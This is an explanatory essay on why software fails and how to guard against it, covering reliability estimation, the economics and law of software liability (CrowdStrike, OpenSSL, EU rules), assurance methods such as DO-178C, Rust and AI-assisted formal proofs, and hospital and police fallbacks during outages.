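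Bishop and colleagues wanted to combine testing with an expert's judgement. Suppose an expert has studied how a team built a system and is 99% sure that it fails fewer than 5 times in 10,000 demands. The worst case consistent with this is a 1% chance that the system fails every time, so before any testing, the cautious estimate is about 105 failures in 10,000. But a system that always fails would fail its first test. After 50 demands without a failure, the cautious estimate drops to 5.7 in 10,000. By the formula above, 50 tests alone would rule out only failure rates above about 6%.

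This is a large gain from a small test, but most of it comes from the expert's judgement. The tests rule out the possibility that the expert was disastrously wrong, but the estimate can never fall below the 5 in 10,000 the expert began with. To go lower, the expert must also give some chance that the system has no faults at all. Littlewood cites research in which physicists were regularly overconfident in their estimates, and there is no obvious reason to expect better from software assessors.

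Littlewood and John Rushby developed the idea of a possibly faultless system in a 2012 paper, after Littlewood had given an early version of the argument in 2000. The idea suits a design like Sizewell B's, which has a complex main system and a simple backup. Suppose the main system fails once in 10,000 demands, and engineers are 99% sure that the backup is faultless, meaning that it will never fail. Even if a faulty backup failed every time the main system did, the chance of both failing on a given demand would be only 1% of one in 10,000, or one in a million.

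Multiplying the probabilities is easier to justify here than it was for two ordinary versions, which tend to fail together because the same inputs are hard for both. Whether the backup is perfect doesn't depend on the input, since it is settled once engineers have built it. Flaws in the two systems could still be linked, because a team that misunderstood the plant could have made mistakes in both.

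The argument also needs evidence for the 99%. A simple design helps provide it, and so does formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. But a perfect backup also needs the right specification, and proving that MCAS met its specification would not have made it safer. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting data on how far to trust such proofs, such as how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

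## Why do software makers underinvest in safeguards?

Inexpensive checks could have prevented some of the largest outages. A test on a single Windows machine would probably have exposed the fault in the file CrowdStrike released in July 2024. Economists explain why a capable company might skip such a test by asking who pays when the software fails. In the best-known version of this explanation, *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that bad incentives cause insecurity at least as much as bad technology does.

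### Harm that falls on someone else

Anderson began with fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, and banks there grew careless. American banks suffered much less fraud even though they spent less on security. These few countries differed in other ways too, but the comparison fits Anderson's general rule that trouble is likely when the people who could protect a system are not the people who suffer when it fails.

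Suppose that a safeguard costs a software maker 10, saves the maker 4 and saves everyone else 50.

| | Maker | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the safeguard | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| Harm avoided | +4 | +50 | +54 |
| Net effect | −6 | +50 | +44 |

A maker that cares only about profit leaves the safeguard out, and society as a whole is worse off by 44. Economists call the 50 an externality, a cost that falls on people other than the decision-maker.

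Some of those people are customers. If customers bear 30 of the 50 and know it, they should be willing to pay up to 30 more for the safer product, and the maker would profit from adding the safeguard. Outsiders don't buy the product, so the maker can't charge them more for a safer one. The passengers stranded in July 2024, for example, had not chosen their airline's security software. Anderson reports a similar point by the economist Hal Varian about home computers that attackers hijack to flood websites with traffic. Varian argued that the computers' owners might spend $100 to protect themselves but hardly $1 to protect Amazon.

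The sociologist Dean Curran claims more broadly in Asia Times that digital companies keep most of the benefits of their products and push the risks onto society. The claim about risks is easier to support than the one about benefits, because users also gain a great deal from software, much of which is free.

### Quality that buyers cannot see

Customers will pay for a safeguard only if they can tell it is there. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970 using the market for used cars, and Anderson applied it to security. If a market has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones ("lemons") worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers can tell them apart, a buyer has an even chance of getting either and will offer $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only lemons remain. Once buyers notice, the price falls to $1,000.

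Buyers have little reason to pay more for quality they can't judge, so a software maker that spends heavily on checking has the same problem as the owner of a good used car in Akerlof's "The Market for 'Lemons'". A hospital can compare the screens and prices of two prescribing systems in an afternoon, but not how carefully each team looked for faults. Unlike Akerlof's car sellers, software makers often don't know the quality of their own product either, because very low failure rates are so hard to measure.

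Sellers can try to show that their products are good by offering a warranty. CrowdStrike offers one to customers of its Falcon Complete service, covering certain costs if an attacker breaches their systems. According to CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*, a legal note in its annual report for the year ending January 2026, the warranty has not cost the company any material amount. But it covers only breaches, so it does not compensate customers when Falcon itself crashes their computers.

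Independent inspection is another remedy, but its effectiveness depends on who pays the inspector. Under an early American scheme, the Orange Book, the government evaluated products that it would rely on. Under its international successor, the Common Criteria, the vendor pays a commercial laboratory and can shop around for the most lenient one. Anderson had taken part in about half a dozen disputes over such evaluations and found the scheme unsatisfactory in every one. Disputed cases are not a fair sample, but vendors do have the incentive he described to choose a lenient laboratory.

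### Speed first, lock-in afterwards

A software maker that spends an extra year on testing may find that a rival already has the market. The first copy of a program may cost millions, while further copies cost almost nothing, and many programs become more useful as more people adopt them. Customers prefer the system with the most programs, and programmers write for the system with the most customers, so a small early lead can grow into dominance. Anderson described the resulting attitude as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", and thought it perfectly rational in such markets.

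By version 3, many customers cannot easily leave. Suppose switching to a rival would cost a company $5,000 for retraining staff and converting files, and the company expects the switch to save it $3,000 in outages. The company stays, so its supplier loses nothing by being less reliable.

Even a maker that spends money on finding faults may gain little security. Anderson imagined a large program with a million faults, each of which would take a tester a billion hours on average to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one fault. A defender who tests for 10 million hours finds about 10,000, but there is only a 1% chance that the attacker's fault is among them. Anderson's paper gives 100,000 faults and 10%, which is ten times what his assumptions imply, so the correct figures strengthen his case. The defender does much better by removing a whole class of faults at once,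 for example with a new compiler, the tool that turns a programmer's text into a working program.

### How investors and customers reacted

If this explanation is right, failures should usually cost software makers little. Rahul Telang and Sunil Wattal found in 2007 that a software maker's share price fell by about 0.6% on average on the day a vulnerability in its software was announced. Some falls are much larger, though. SolarWinds lost about 40% of its value in the week after news broke that spies had hidden code in its updates.

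CrowdStrike's shares fell by more than a third in the weeks after its outage but recovered within about half a year. Before the outage the company was worth about $83 billion. By late November 2026 it was worth about $235 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.

Customers mostly stayed too. Gross retention, the share of existing subscription revenue that a company keeps, not counting new sales, remained around 97%. CrowdStrike acknowledged slower sales in its annual report and said it had offered customers packages of discounts, free extras and longer subscriptions. The yearly value of its subscriptions had grown by 34% in the year to January 2024. Growth fell to 23% the next year, although it had begun to slow before the outage, then rose to 24% the year after and 25% by July 2026. TNOnline's *CrowdStrike reverte prejuízo, supera projeções e anuncia acordo para aquisição de empresa* reports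 that revenue in the quarter to October 2026 was 28% higher than a year earlier, and that CrowdStrike had agreed to buy another security company, Zscaler, for about $43.9 billion.

CrowdStrike recorded $178 million in expenses related to the outage over two financial years, after insurance. That is about 2% of its revenue in those years, and well under half of what Delta Air Lines alone says it lost. The figure excludes the discounts and any sales CrowdStrike lost.

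This fits the theory of lock-in, but customers may also have stayed because they thought Falcon stopped attacks well and CrowdStrike would not repeat the mistake. The company did start releasing its data files in stages and giving customers more control over when they receive them. Lost sales were therefore enough to prompt a cheap safeguard, but only after the damage was done.

### Software that everyone uses and few pay for

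Open-source software can also have too few safeguards, as OpenSSL shows, even though it seems to avoid several of these problems. Anyone can inspect the code, and volunteers have no quarterly sales target.

OpenSSL is a free library that encrypts traffic between websites and their visitors. One of its features, the heartbeat, let a computer check that a connection was still open by sending a short message and stating its length. The other computer sent the message back. Starting with a version released in March 2012, OpenSSL did not check the stated length. An attacker could send one character, claim to have sent 64,000, and receive whatever lay next to it in the other computer's memory, sometimes including passwords and encryption keys. Researchers at Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon found the fault independently, and it became public in April 2014 under the name Heartbleed. About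 half a million secure web servers were vulnerable.

Steve Marquess, who handled OpenSSL's finances, then explained that the project received about $2,000 a year in donations and had one full-time developer. It also earned money from contracts, but those mostly paid for features particular customers wanted, and nobody had ordered a general search for faults.

Suppose 10,000 companies each lose $1,000 a year to faults in shared software that one more developer would prevent. Together they lose $10 million, and the developer might cost $200,000. But any company that paid alone would spend $200,000 to save $1,000, so each waits for another to pay. Companies also wait for one another to inspect the code, which helps explain why a fault in OpenSSL's public code lasted two years. A very large user may have enough at stake to act alone, as Google did when it created its own version of OpenSSL in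 2014.

After Heartbleed, the Linux Foundation persuaded about a dozen large technology companies to pledge at least $100,000 a year each for three years. The money paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and helped other projects. OpenSSL has since received money from Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, a public body that funds the upkeep of open-source software. An OpenSSL representative writes in Infosecurity Magazine that some of the lessons of Heartbleed are beginning to fade, just as AI tools are greatly increasing the number of vulnerability reports the project receives.

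The money also tends to go to well-known projects. Ten years after Heartbleed, a single unpaid volunteer was still maintaining xz when an attacker exploited his need for help.

### What customers can recover

Most software licences disclaim responsibility for faults or cap what the maker has to pay. Cloud providers usually promise service credits, a discount on the monthly bill when availability falls below a target. Microsoft's standard terms have long offered half a month's fee if availability drops below 99%. A customer who lost Microsoft 365 for 23 hours and 50 minutes in November 2026 had 96.7% availability that month. A firm paying $15 a month for each of its 20 staff could therefore claim $150. The $7 billion estimate of the outage's cost is based on an average of $91 for each lost or damaged working day, so one such day for all 20 staff would cost the firm $1,820.

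Head Topics' *Microsoft outage and FAA flight grounding caused by single network faults* reports that a litigation funder had invited Australian businesses to register for a possible class action over the outage, though nobody had yet filed a case.

The lawsuits against CrowdStrike show how hard it is to recover more in the United States. Delta puts its loss at over $500 million, but its contract caps CrowdStrike's liability and excludes indirect losses, and CrowdStrike says it owes single-digit millions at most, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. In May 2025 a Georgia judge, Kelly Lee Ellerbe, let Delta try to prove gross negligence, partly because Delta alleges that a test on one computer would have caught the error. But she applied the economic loss rule, which generally stops a company from using a negligence claim to get around the limits in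 its contract. She reasoned that two sophisticated companies could have agreed on different terms, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) presented the ruling as a win for Delta. Most of the claims did survive, but the money at stake may be far less than Delta wants.

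People without a contract have done worse. A federal court in Texas dismissed the passengers' suit against CrowdStrike in June 2025, and they appealed. The same court dismissed the shareholders' suit in January 2026. Some compensation may have been paid privately, since Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reports that United Airlines' insurer refuses to pay, arguing that third parties have already compensated the airline in full. CrowdStrike says it has made only small settlement offers to customers and that its own insurers will cover them.

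The United States has no general law that makes software companies pay for the financial harm their faults cause. In 2023 the Biden administration proposed holding them liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions and protecting those that followed good practice, but Congress did not act on it. In January 2026 the Trump administration withdrew a requirement that companies selling software to the federal government attest that they follow secure development practices. American courts are more open to claims of physical injury. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability suit over a teenager's suicide proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company. The parties later settled.

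### Two European laws

The European Union has chosen to regulate how companies make software and also to make it easier for injured people to sue.

| | Cyber Resilience Act | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Secure products | Compensation for people harmed by defects |
| Covers | Hardware and software that connect to a device or network | Almost all products, now including software and AI |
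| Start date | Reporting from 11 September 2026, most other duties from 11 December 2027 | Products released after 8 December 2026 |
| Enforced by | National authorities, with fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover | Injured people, through the courts |
| Open-source software developed outside any business | Exempt | Exempt |

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers must build security into a product and handle its vulnerabilities for as long as they support it. Cyber Exchange's *From Across the Channel* notes that some products may need an outside assessment before they go on sale. Manufacturers must already report severe security incidents and any vulnerability in their products that attackers are exploiting. They have 24 hours after learning of the problem to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notice. Before this duty took effect, companies mostly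 shared such information voluntarily (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026, *Get Ready*). The Act may also make quality a little easier for buyers to see, because manufacturers will have to state how long they will support a product.

The Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not careless, and a contract cannot remove that duty. It covers injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to personal property and loss of personal data. A manufacturer can also be liable for failing to provide a security update. But only individuals can claim, and lost business income does not count. A patient injured by a faulty prescribing system could sue its maker, but Delta could not use the directive to recover the cost of 7,000 cancelled flights. Most of the measured cost of recent outages comes from business losses like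 Delta's.

The directive takes effect through national laws, which many countries have been slow to pass. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that, less than four months before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had passed theirs. Twelve more had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and five had made no visible progress. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person would generally have to sue under the old national law, although courts must interpret it in line with the directive as far as they can.

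### Should makers pay for all the harm?

Under strict liability, makers pay for harm caused by faults in their products even if they took reasonable care. Some critics of the present system want to extend it to business losses. One objection is that makers would raise prices to cover extra checks, insurance and lawyers, and small companies might leave the market, so customers would depend on even fewer suppliers. A single fault could also bankrupt a useful company. CrowdStrike had $4.3 billion in cash in January 2025, less than the estimated loss to Fortune 500 companies from the outage it caused.

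Supporters of liability can reply that customers already bear the harm from outages. In the example at the start of this section, they would pay at most 10 more to avoid harm of 50. Liability also lets makers judge whether a safeguard is worth its cost, which a fixed rule does not. A maker that had to pay for all the harm would still rightly skip a safeguard that cost 60 and prevented harm of 54.

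The risk of bankruptcy is a good argument against unlimited liability but a weaker one against partial liability. The maker in the example breaks even on the safeguard once it bears 12% of the harm to others (6 of the 50). A cap that isn't too low could therefore keep companies solvent and still change what they do. CrowdStrike says it could owe single-digit millions, which is less than 2% of Delta's claimed loss.

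Volunteers are a more serious concern, because someone who gives code away cannot raise its price to pay for insurance and may stop publishing it. Both European laws exempt unpaid work for this reason. The Cyber Resilience Act also requires companies to check the open-source components in their products and to report any vulnerabilities they find to the components' maintainers. That puts the burden on businesses that earn money from the code, though it doesn't require them to fund a maintainer.

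Liability might also slow patches. A company that has to pay for the damage from a bad update has a reason to test longer, and attackers can exploit the old fault in the meantime. The company may also fear that a patch will look like an admission of fault. But American courts generally do not accept a later repair as proof that the maker was at fault, and the European directive discourages delay by holding makers liable for missing security updates. The net effect is hard to predict because nobody has yet seen the directive at work.

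Cause is also hard to prove. Large outages often have several causes, as Microsoft's did in November 2026, and the victim's own choices can affect how much it loses. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026) reports that Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights in five days after the CrowdStrike update, while United cancelled about 1,500. If Delta could have recovered as quickly as United, much of its loss was avoidable, and full compensation would give airlines less reason to prepare.

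Courts can divide a loss between the parties, as they do after car accidents, but they need evidence that the maker usually holds. The European directive lets judges order makers to disclose it. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, a judge can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, unless the maker shows otherwise. The presumption will sometimes make the wrong company pay, but without it few individuals could afford to bring a case. Even Delta, with all its resources, was still gathering evidence in March 2026, more than a year after it sued.

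## Have safeguards really fallen behind, and which ones work?

Aircraft makers, Google's Android team and several research groups have greatly reduced particular kinds of software fault despite weak incentives. Their results are the best evidence against the American agencies' claim that assurance is falling ever further behind production. The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* made that claim in 2007, warning that improvements in dependability were not matching the growth in complexity. But its expert committee also conceded that it had too little data to tell whether software was becoming more or less dependable. With so little data on software as a whole, the best way to test the claim is to look at individual safeguards.

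### Airliner software

Aviation regulators accept the DO-178C standard as the usual way to show that aircraft software is fit to fly. It keeps most of its 1992 predecessor, DO-178B, and adds guidance on newer methods such as formal verification. Developers assign each program a level based on the worst effect its failure could have, then meet a list of objectives for that level. For example, they must review the design, trace every requirement to the code and tests that cover it, and have independent people check some of the work. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) gives the figures for DO-178B.

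| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Tolerable rate per flight hour | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | 66 |
| B | A crew too overloaded to rely on | 1 in 10 million | 65 |
| C | A less serious loss of safety | 1 in 100,000 | 57 |

Level A software has to meet only one more objective than Level B software but is supposed to fail a hundred times less often. The extra objective is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself, as Mobility Engineering Technology's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* explains. Suppose a program releases the braking devices only if there is weight on both the left and right wheels. Three tests are enough: weight on both wheels, on the left only and on the right only. A similar rule with ten conditions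 needs 11 tests, while trying every combination would take 1,024.

The Airbus that overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993 had a flawed rule much like this one, and its software could have passed all three tests. Rushby found that essentially all failures of flight software came from flawed requirements and none from programming errors, which suggests the industry is very good at removing such errors.

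Aviation software's safety record is impressive too. Rushby wrote in 2011 that nobody had blamed software error for any crash in passenger service. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that came later, the software met its requirements, but the requirements were flawed. Warning systems that depend on software have also largely eliminated accidents in which disoriented pilots fly sound aircraft into the ground, which used to account for half of all aviation deaths.

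The standard's share of the credit is harder to determine. Rushby pointed out that investigators also study every accident, that aircraft designs change slowly, and that the few companies in the business have long experience. He estimated from known incidents that recent flight software may fail about once in 10 million hours, a hundred times as often as the Level A target allows.

The National Research Council cited a study that found no discernible difference between software certified to Level A and Level B in the faults that remained, many of them serious. It also cited a survey in which 75% of respondents called the cost and time of MC/DC testing substantial or nearly prohibitive, 59% said the testing rarely revealed errors, and 12% said it never did. Daniel Jackson, the MIT computer scientist who chaired the council's committee, again criticized MC/DC in *A Direct Path to Dependable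 Software* as extremely costly and unproven in its benefits.

This is good evidence against one expensive test but little evidence about the standard as a whole, because Levels A and B share 65 objectives. MC/DC also has uses that an error count would not measure. Rushby notes that it forces developers to write very detailed requirements and exposes code that no requirement calls for.

### Claims, evidence and expertise

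The committee wanted developers to argue directly that their product is safe, instead of showing that they had followed a prescribed process. Its alternative has three parts:

- **Explicit claims.** The developer states which properties matter, how reliable each must be and what the claim assumes about the surroundings. A railway signal might be allowed to show a wrong "stop" once in 10,000 hours but a wrong "go" only once in 100 million, because a wrong "stop" only delays trains.
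- **Evidence.** Tests and analysis support each claim in a written argument, which engineers call a safety case. The National Research Council suggested that checking the argument should cost no more than a tenth as much as building it.
- **Expertise.** Developers can choose their own methods, so they have to know enough to choose well.

This approach might have caught the mistake behind the Warsaw accident. If the developers had claimed that the software would block the brakes only in flight, they would have had to assume that an aircraft without weight on both wheels must be flying, and someone might have questioned that assumption.

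The committee's best example of direct measures working better than certification came from Microsoft. The company spent many millions of dollars having Windows 2000 evaluated under the Common Criteria. For Windows Server 2003, its engineers listed likely attacks and scanned the code with automatic tools during development. The newer system had about half the rate of critical vulnerabilities, even before its own evaluation. But this is a comparison of only two products, and a committee member had worked on it at Microsoft.

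After a British Nimrod military aircraft crashed in 2006, an independent review found that its safety case was worthless. Rushby worries that a safety case, as a one-off argument, gets less collective scrutiny than a standard that an entire industry has debated for years.

### Languages that prevent mistakes

Much of the world's older software is written in C or C++, languages that let a program read or write memory outside the space reserved for its data. The Heartbleed fault in OpenSSL leaked passwords this way. Memory-safe languages such as Rust either reject such code before it runs or stop the program before it goes out of bounds.

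Google began moving new Android code to memory-safe languages around 2019, when memory errors accounted for 76% of Android's vulnerabilities. According to Google, their share fell to 35% in 2022, 24% in 2024, and below 20% in 2025. The number of memory vulnerabilities also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022. But the shares imply that other vulnerabilities rose from about 70 to about 160 over those three years, perhaps because researchers looked harder for them.

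Google achieved this without rewriting most of its old code. Its engineers found that most memory vulnerabilities are in new or recently changed code, because people find and fix the faults in older code over time. They estimated that new code has 3.4 to 7.4 times as many vulnerabilities per line as five-year-old code. So the number of memory vulnerabilities falls if all new code is memory-safe, even if nobody replaces the old code.

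By November 2025, Android had about 5 million lines of Rust. Google had found one potential memory vulnerability in that code, and found it before release. Android's C and C++ code has historically had about 1,000 such vulnerabilities per million lines. The Rust code is newer and attackers have had less time to study it, but that can hardly explain such a large difference.

Switching from C++ to Rust may even save money once programmers have learned the language. Google reported that it had to roll back larger Rust changes about a quarter as often as similar C++ changes, and that Rust changes spent 25% less time in review. These comparisons are less convincing because teams choose which work to do in Rust.

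Memory safety does little against other kinds of fault. The Cloudflare program that crashed in November 2025, when a file exceeded its limit, was written in Rust, a memory-safe language. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports a logic fault in the Rust compiler. It also reports a logic fault in the Rust firmware of Caliptra, a security component built into chips. That fault could let a chip run unverified software.

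### Proofs by people and by AI

Formal verification can rule out logic faults too, provided someone can state exactly what the program should do. In 2009 a team in Australia proved that seL4, a small operating-system kernel, meets its specification. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C, and *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the proof at 200,000 lines and 20 person-years, or about half a working day per line of the kernel.

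The kernel later withstood an attack by a team of professional hackers in a trial run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The team started with control of one part of an unmanned helicopter's computer and could not break into the rest.

CompCert, a C compiler, is another verified program. Its proofs are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). Researchers at the University of Utah tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and reported more than 325 faults. After about six years of processor time, they had found no case where the verified part of CompCert produced wrong code. But in 2017 another group found 16 faults in three verified systems that run across several computers. Most were where verified code met unverified code.

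These studies provide some of the data that Littlewood and Strigini had complained nobody was collecting. They suggest that a proof is very reliable for the part of a system it covers, and that engineers should look for problems where that part meets the rest of the system.

AI has made proofs far easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude, in a project with the verification company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests programs by fuzzing, which means feeding them huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes.

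Claude turned the existing fuzz tests into mathematical statements, for example that a test program will never make a memory error on any input up to a set size. It then wrote proofs of these statements for the compiled code, and a separate program called Rocq checked the proofs.

Even a 100-byte input has about 10²⁴¹ possible values. A fuzzer that tried a billion a second for a century would cover about 3 × 10¹⁸ of them, while a proof covers them all. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* describes a fault in an image decoder that appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. Claude fixed faults it found and proved the corrected versions.

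The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026). That is 900 times as long as the seL4 proof, and far more than people could review. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) argued before the project that nobody would need to review such proofs. A proof checker is a small program that rejects any invalid proof, so a model that writes nonsense has to try again.

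People do still need to check what the proofs are about, because they leave out a good deal:

- They do not cover inputs above the size limit. A limit of one megabyte, for instance, would have excluded the image-decoder fault.
- They apply only to programs that do one thing at a time. Amazon's outage of October 2025 began with a race between two processes, which is outside their scope.
- They concern code compiled for RISC-V processors in a simulated version of Linux, while most phones and servers use other processors.
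- They cover 239 entry points, the places where a test calls into a library. Code that these tests never reach has no guarantee.

A proof that an image decoder makes no memory errors does not show that it displays the right picture. Proving that would also require someone to write a specification of the right picture. Metz makes a similar point in *Cyber Defence* about the start-ups now building AI systems to verify software, and adds that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using a program.

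### Does releasing faster break more?

Many managers assume that software is safer if it changes less often. DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a research programme that Google has owned since 2018, has tested this assumption by surveying software teams in most years since 2014. It asks how often they release changes and what share of releases cause failures that need urgent repair. The 2024 survey sorted teams into four groups.

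| Share of teams | How often they release | Releases that cause a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 19% | Whenever they need to, often several times a day | 5% |
| 22% | Once a day to once a week | 20% |
| 35% | Once a week to once a month | 10% |
| 25% | Once a month to once every six months | 40% |

The fastest teams report an eighth of the failure rate of the slowest, although the rate doesn't fall steadily with speed among the teams in between. The usual explanation is that frequent releases are small, and small changes are easier to check and undo.

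Part of the difference may simply reflect how many changes each release contains. Suppose a team makes 100 changes, each with a 1% chance of causing a failure. If it releases them all together, the release has a 63% chance of failing. If it releases them one at a time, 1% of releases fail on average. The failure rate per release is 63 times lower, but the expected number of faults is the same. Releasing changes separately still helps, because the team has only one recent change to examine when a release fails.

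In DORA's 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 people, 90% used AI at work. Teams that used more AI released more software, whereas in 2024 they had released less, but their releases were less stable in both years. DORA suggested in 2024 that AI makes it easy to write large changes, which would undo the advantage of small releases. It now describes AI as an amplifier that helps well-organised teams and exposes the weaknesses of others. The answers date from mid-2025, and AI agents have become much more capable since, so the relationship may have changed.

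Surveys like these can't show that releasing often makes software safer, since skilled teams may both release more often and build safer software. The answers come from volunteers who estimate their own failure rates, and a team with poor monitoring may report few failures because it misses most of them. The surveys also barely capture rare disasters. CrowdStrike would probably have scored well the day before its outage, because it had been sending out data files quickly and mostly without trouble.

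### Why better methods did not spread

In *Escaping the Quicksand*, Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod (2026) blame habits that go back 75 years. Engineers use ordinary prose to describe what a system should do. This prose is usually ambiguous, and a computer cannot check a program against it. Engineers then test the program on some inputs and fix whatever fails.

Another obstacle is that the basic designs of today's processors and languages date from the 1960s and 1970s, when memory was scarce and attacks were almost unknown. Too much software now depends on these designs for anyone to replace them all. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod also blame market incentives, and criticise their own field because some researchers presented proof as an alternative to testing and expected programmers to change how they worked.

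Google's experience with Android suggests that old code is less of an obstacle than they imply, at least for memory errors. But programmers can reduce those errors by switching languages, whereas most other faults can't be defined without a written statement of what the program should do.

Their remedy is to write specifications that a computer can run as tests. Suppose a hospital program splits a daily dose of medicine into several smaller doses, measured in whole milligrams. The prose specification might ask it to "divide the daily dose equally". A specification that runs could be a few lines of Python:

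```python
def allowed(daily, times, doses):
    return (len(doses) == times
            and sum(doses) == daily
            and max(doses) - min(doses) <= 1)
```

The specification accepts an answer only if the number of doses is right, the doses add up to the daily dose, and no two differ by more than a milligram. A programmer testing by hand might try 900 milligrams in three doses, get 300 for each, and move on. But the program may round down, splitting 1,000 milligrams into three doses of 333 and giving the patient a milligram too little. The specification rejects that answer and accepts 334, 333 and 333 in any order.

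Nobody has to work out the correct answers in advance, so a computer can try millions of random amounts. With three doses a day, about two-thirds of amounts would expose this fault.

Writing the specification also forces somebody to decide what happens to the leftover milligram, which the prose version left open. The same few lines could later be used as the statement to prove in a formal proof. They are still incomplete, because a program that divided a fatal dose evenly would satisfy them.

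Programmers can do this today, but proving things about large systems also requires exact definitions of the languages and processors they use. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod think building these definitions would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, which no single company has enough reason to pay. They work in this field and might receive some of the money. They argue for the method in their paper but don't measure how many faults it prevents.

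Anthropic's tests on logic faults give their argument some support. Help Net Security reports that Claude Mythos 5 reviewed older versions of programs containing 21 known faults and found 11 from the code alone, but 20 when researchers also told it which rule the code was supposed to obey. When the model instead reasoned informally about why the code was correct, adding the rule raised the count from 8 to all 21. These results probably overstate the benefit of an ordinary specification, because the researchers supplied exactly the rule that each fault broke.

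### How much software is covered

The methods have improved enormously, as Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod acknowledge, but they think software's complexity has grown faster. The best methods are still applied to only a small part of the software in use. The verified seL4 kernel has 8,700 lines of code, while Linux has about 40 million. Claude's proofs cover 123 libraries and OSS-Fuzz tests more than 1,000 projects, but the main public collection of JavaScript packages holds millions more. Hospital prescribing systems have no equivalent of DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software.

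Lines of verified code are a crude measure of protection, because a small verified component can protect a great deal. Google's Chrome browser uses encryption code that has been mathematically proven correct, so billions of people rely on verified code. A verified kernel can also keep a fault in one program from damaging the others, even if none of the programs are verified.

Nobody measures the gap, so it is unclear whether it is still widening. Shaw (2026) writes in *Correctness, confidence, and context* that software engineers still don't systematically understand the relative merits of their assurance methods, nearly twenty years after the National Research Council complained about missing data. The agencies are right that most software lacks strong assurance, but they have not shown that the shortfall is growing ever faster, and for memory errors in Android it shrank within six years.

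## How can essential services keep working when their software fails?

Engineers distinguish reliability, which makes failures rarer, from resilience, which limits the harm when a failure comes. Both can raise availability. If a service runs for F hours on average before it fails and takes R hours to restore, its availability is

F / (F + R)

A service that runs for 1,000 hours between failures and takes 10 hours to restore is available 99.0% of the time. Engineers can raise that to 99.5% by making it fail half as often or restoring it twice as fast.

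Resilience is much easier to check than reliability. A hospital can switch off its prescribing system on a quiet Sunday and time how long the wards take to resume work without it, whereas testing can't realistically show that a program will fail only once in a billion hours. Resilience also helps with faults nobody foresaw, since a paper drug chart works whatever has gone wrong with the computer.

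### Working on paper

When Microsoft's email service failed in November 2026, England's National Health Service turned to "other IT systems or paper records", according to Arab News' *England’s health service triggers contingency after Microsoft outage*. Much of its work seems to have gone ahead. Whittaker's *Microsoft outage sparks chaos across NHS, police and schools* quotes two large hospital trusts, in London and Leeds, that were keeping to their planned procedures or appointments. The evidence for cancelled operations is weaker. Zougla.gr's *Ψηφιακό ντόμινο από το μπλακ άουτ της Microsoft* relays, at third hand, a BBC journalist's report that hospitals cancelled some caesarean appointments because of problems with electronic calendars.

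This was a fairly mild test, because the hospitals mostly lost messages and calendars but kept their patient records. Hospitals in and around Auckland, New Zealand, faced a harder test in early 2026, when they lost access to patient information for about 12 hours. Otago Daily Times' *Massive IT outage at North Island hospitals blamed on govt cuts* describes staff tracking patients on whiteboards while laboratories phoned results through and then sent them on paper by pneumatic tube. Staff were asked in a memo to be "super careful" when labelling blood samples by hand. The health service said that care continued safely, while a union called the situation "complete chaos".

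In 2018, Ethan Larsen and colleagues studied 76 American patient-safety reports from periods of computer downtime. Nearly half concerned laboratory tests, and in 46% of the reports, staff had not followed the downtime procedure or had none to follow. The study covers only reported incidents, so it can't show how often paper procedures work, but it suggests that a written plan is of little use if staff haven't practised it.

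Even with a good plan, patients are worse off than when the computers work. American hospitals must have plans for emergencies that disable their systems, yet Neprash and colleagues found more deaths during ransomware attacks. Police backups also fell short during a Microsoft outage in November 2026. Some London control rooms went back to pen, paper and handheld radios, and an officer told LBC that they would have missed some messages (*Microsoft outage causes 'absolute carnage'*). Police forces usually email each other for help with searches for missing people.

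A fallback can also be spare equipment. When a computer problem closed operating theatres at a hospital in Jyväskylä, Finland, staff reopened them all within a few hours using portable devices, according to MTV Uutiset's *KSML*. The hospital postponed 18 operations, on a day when it would normally do about 60.

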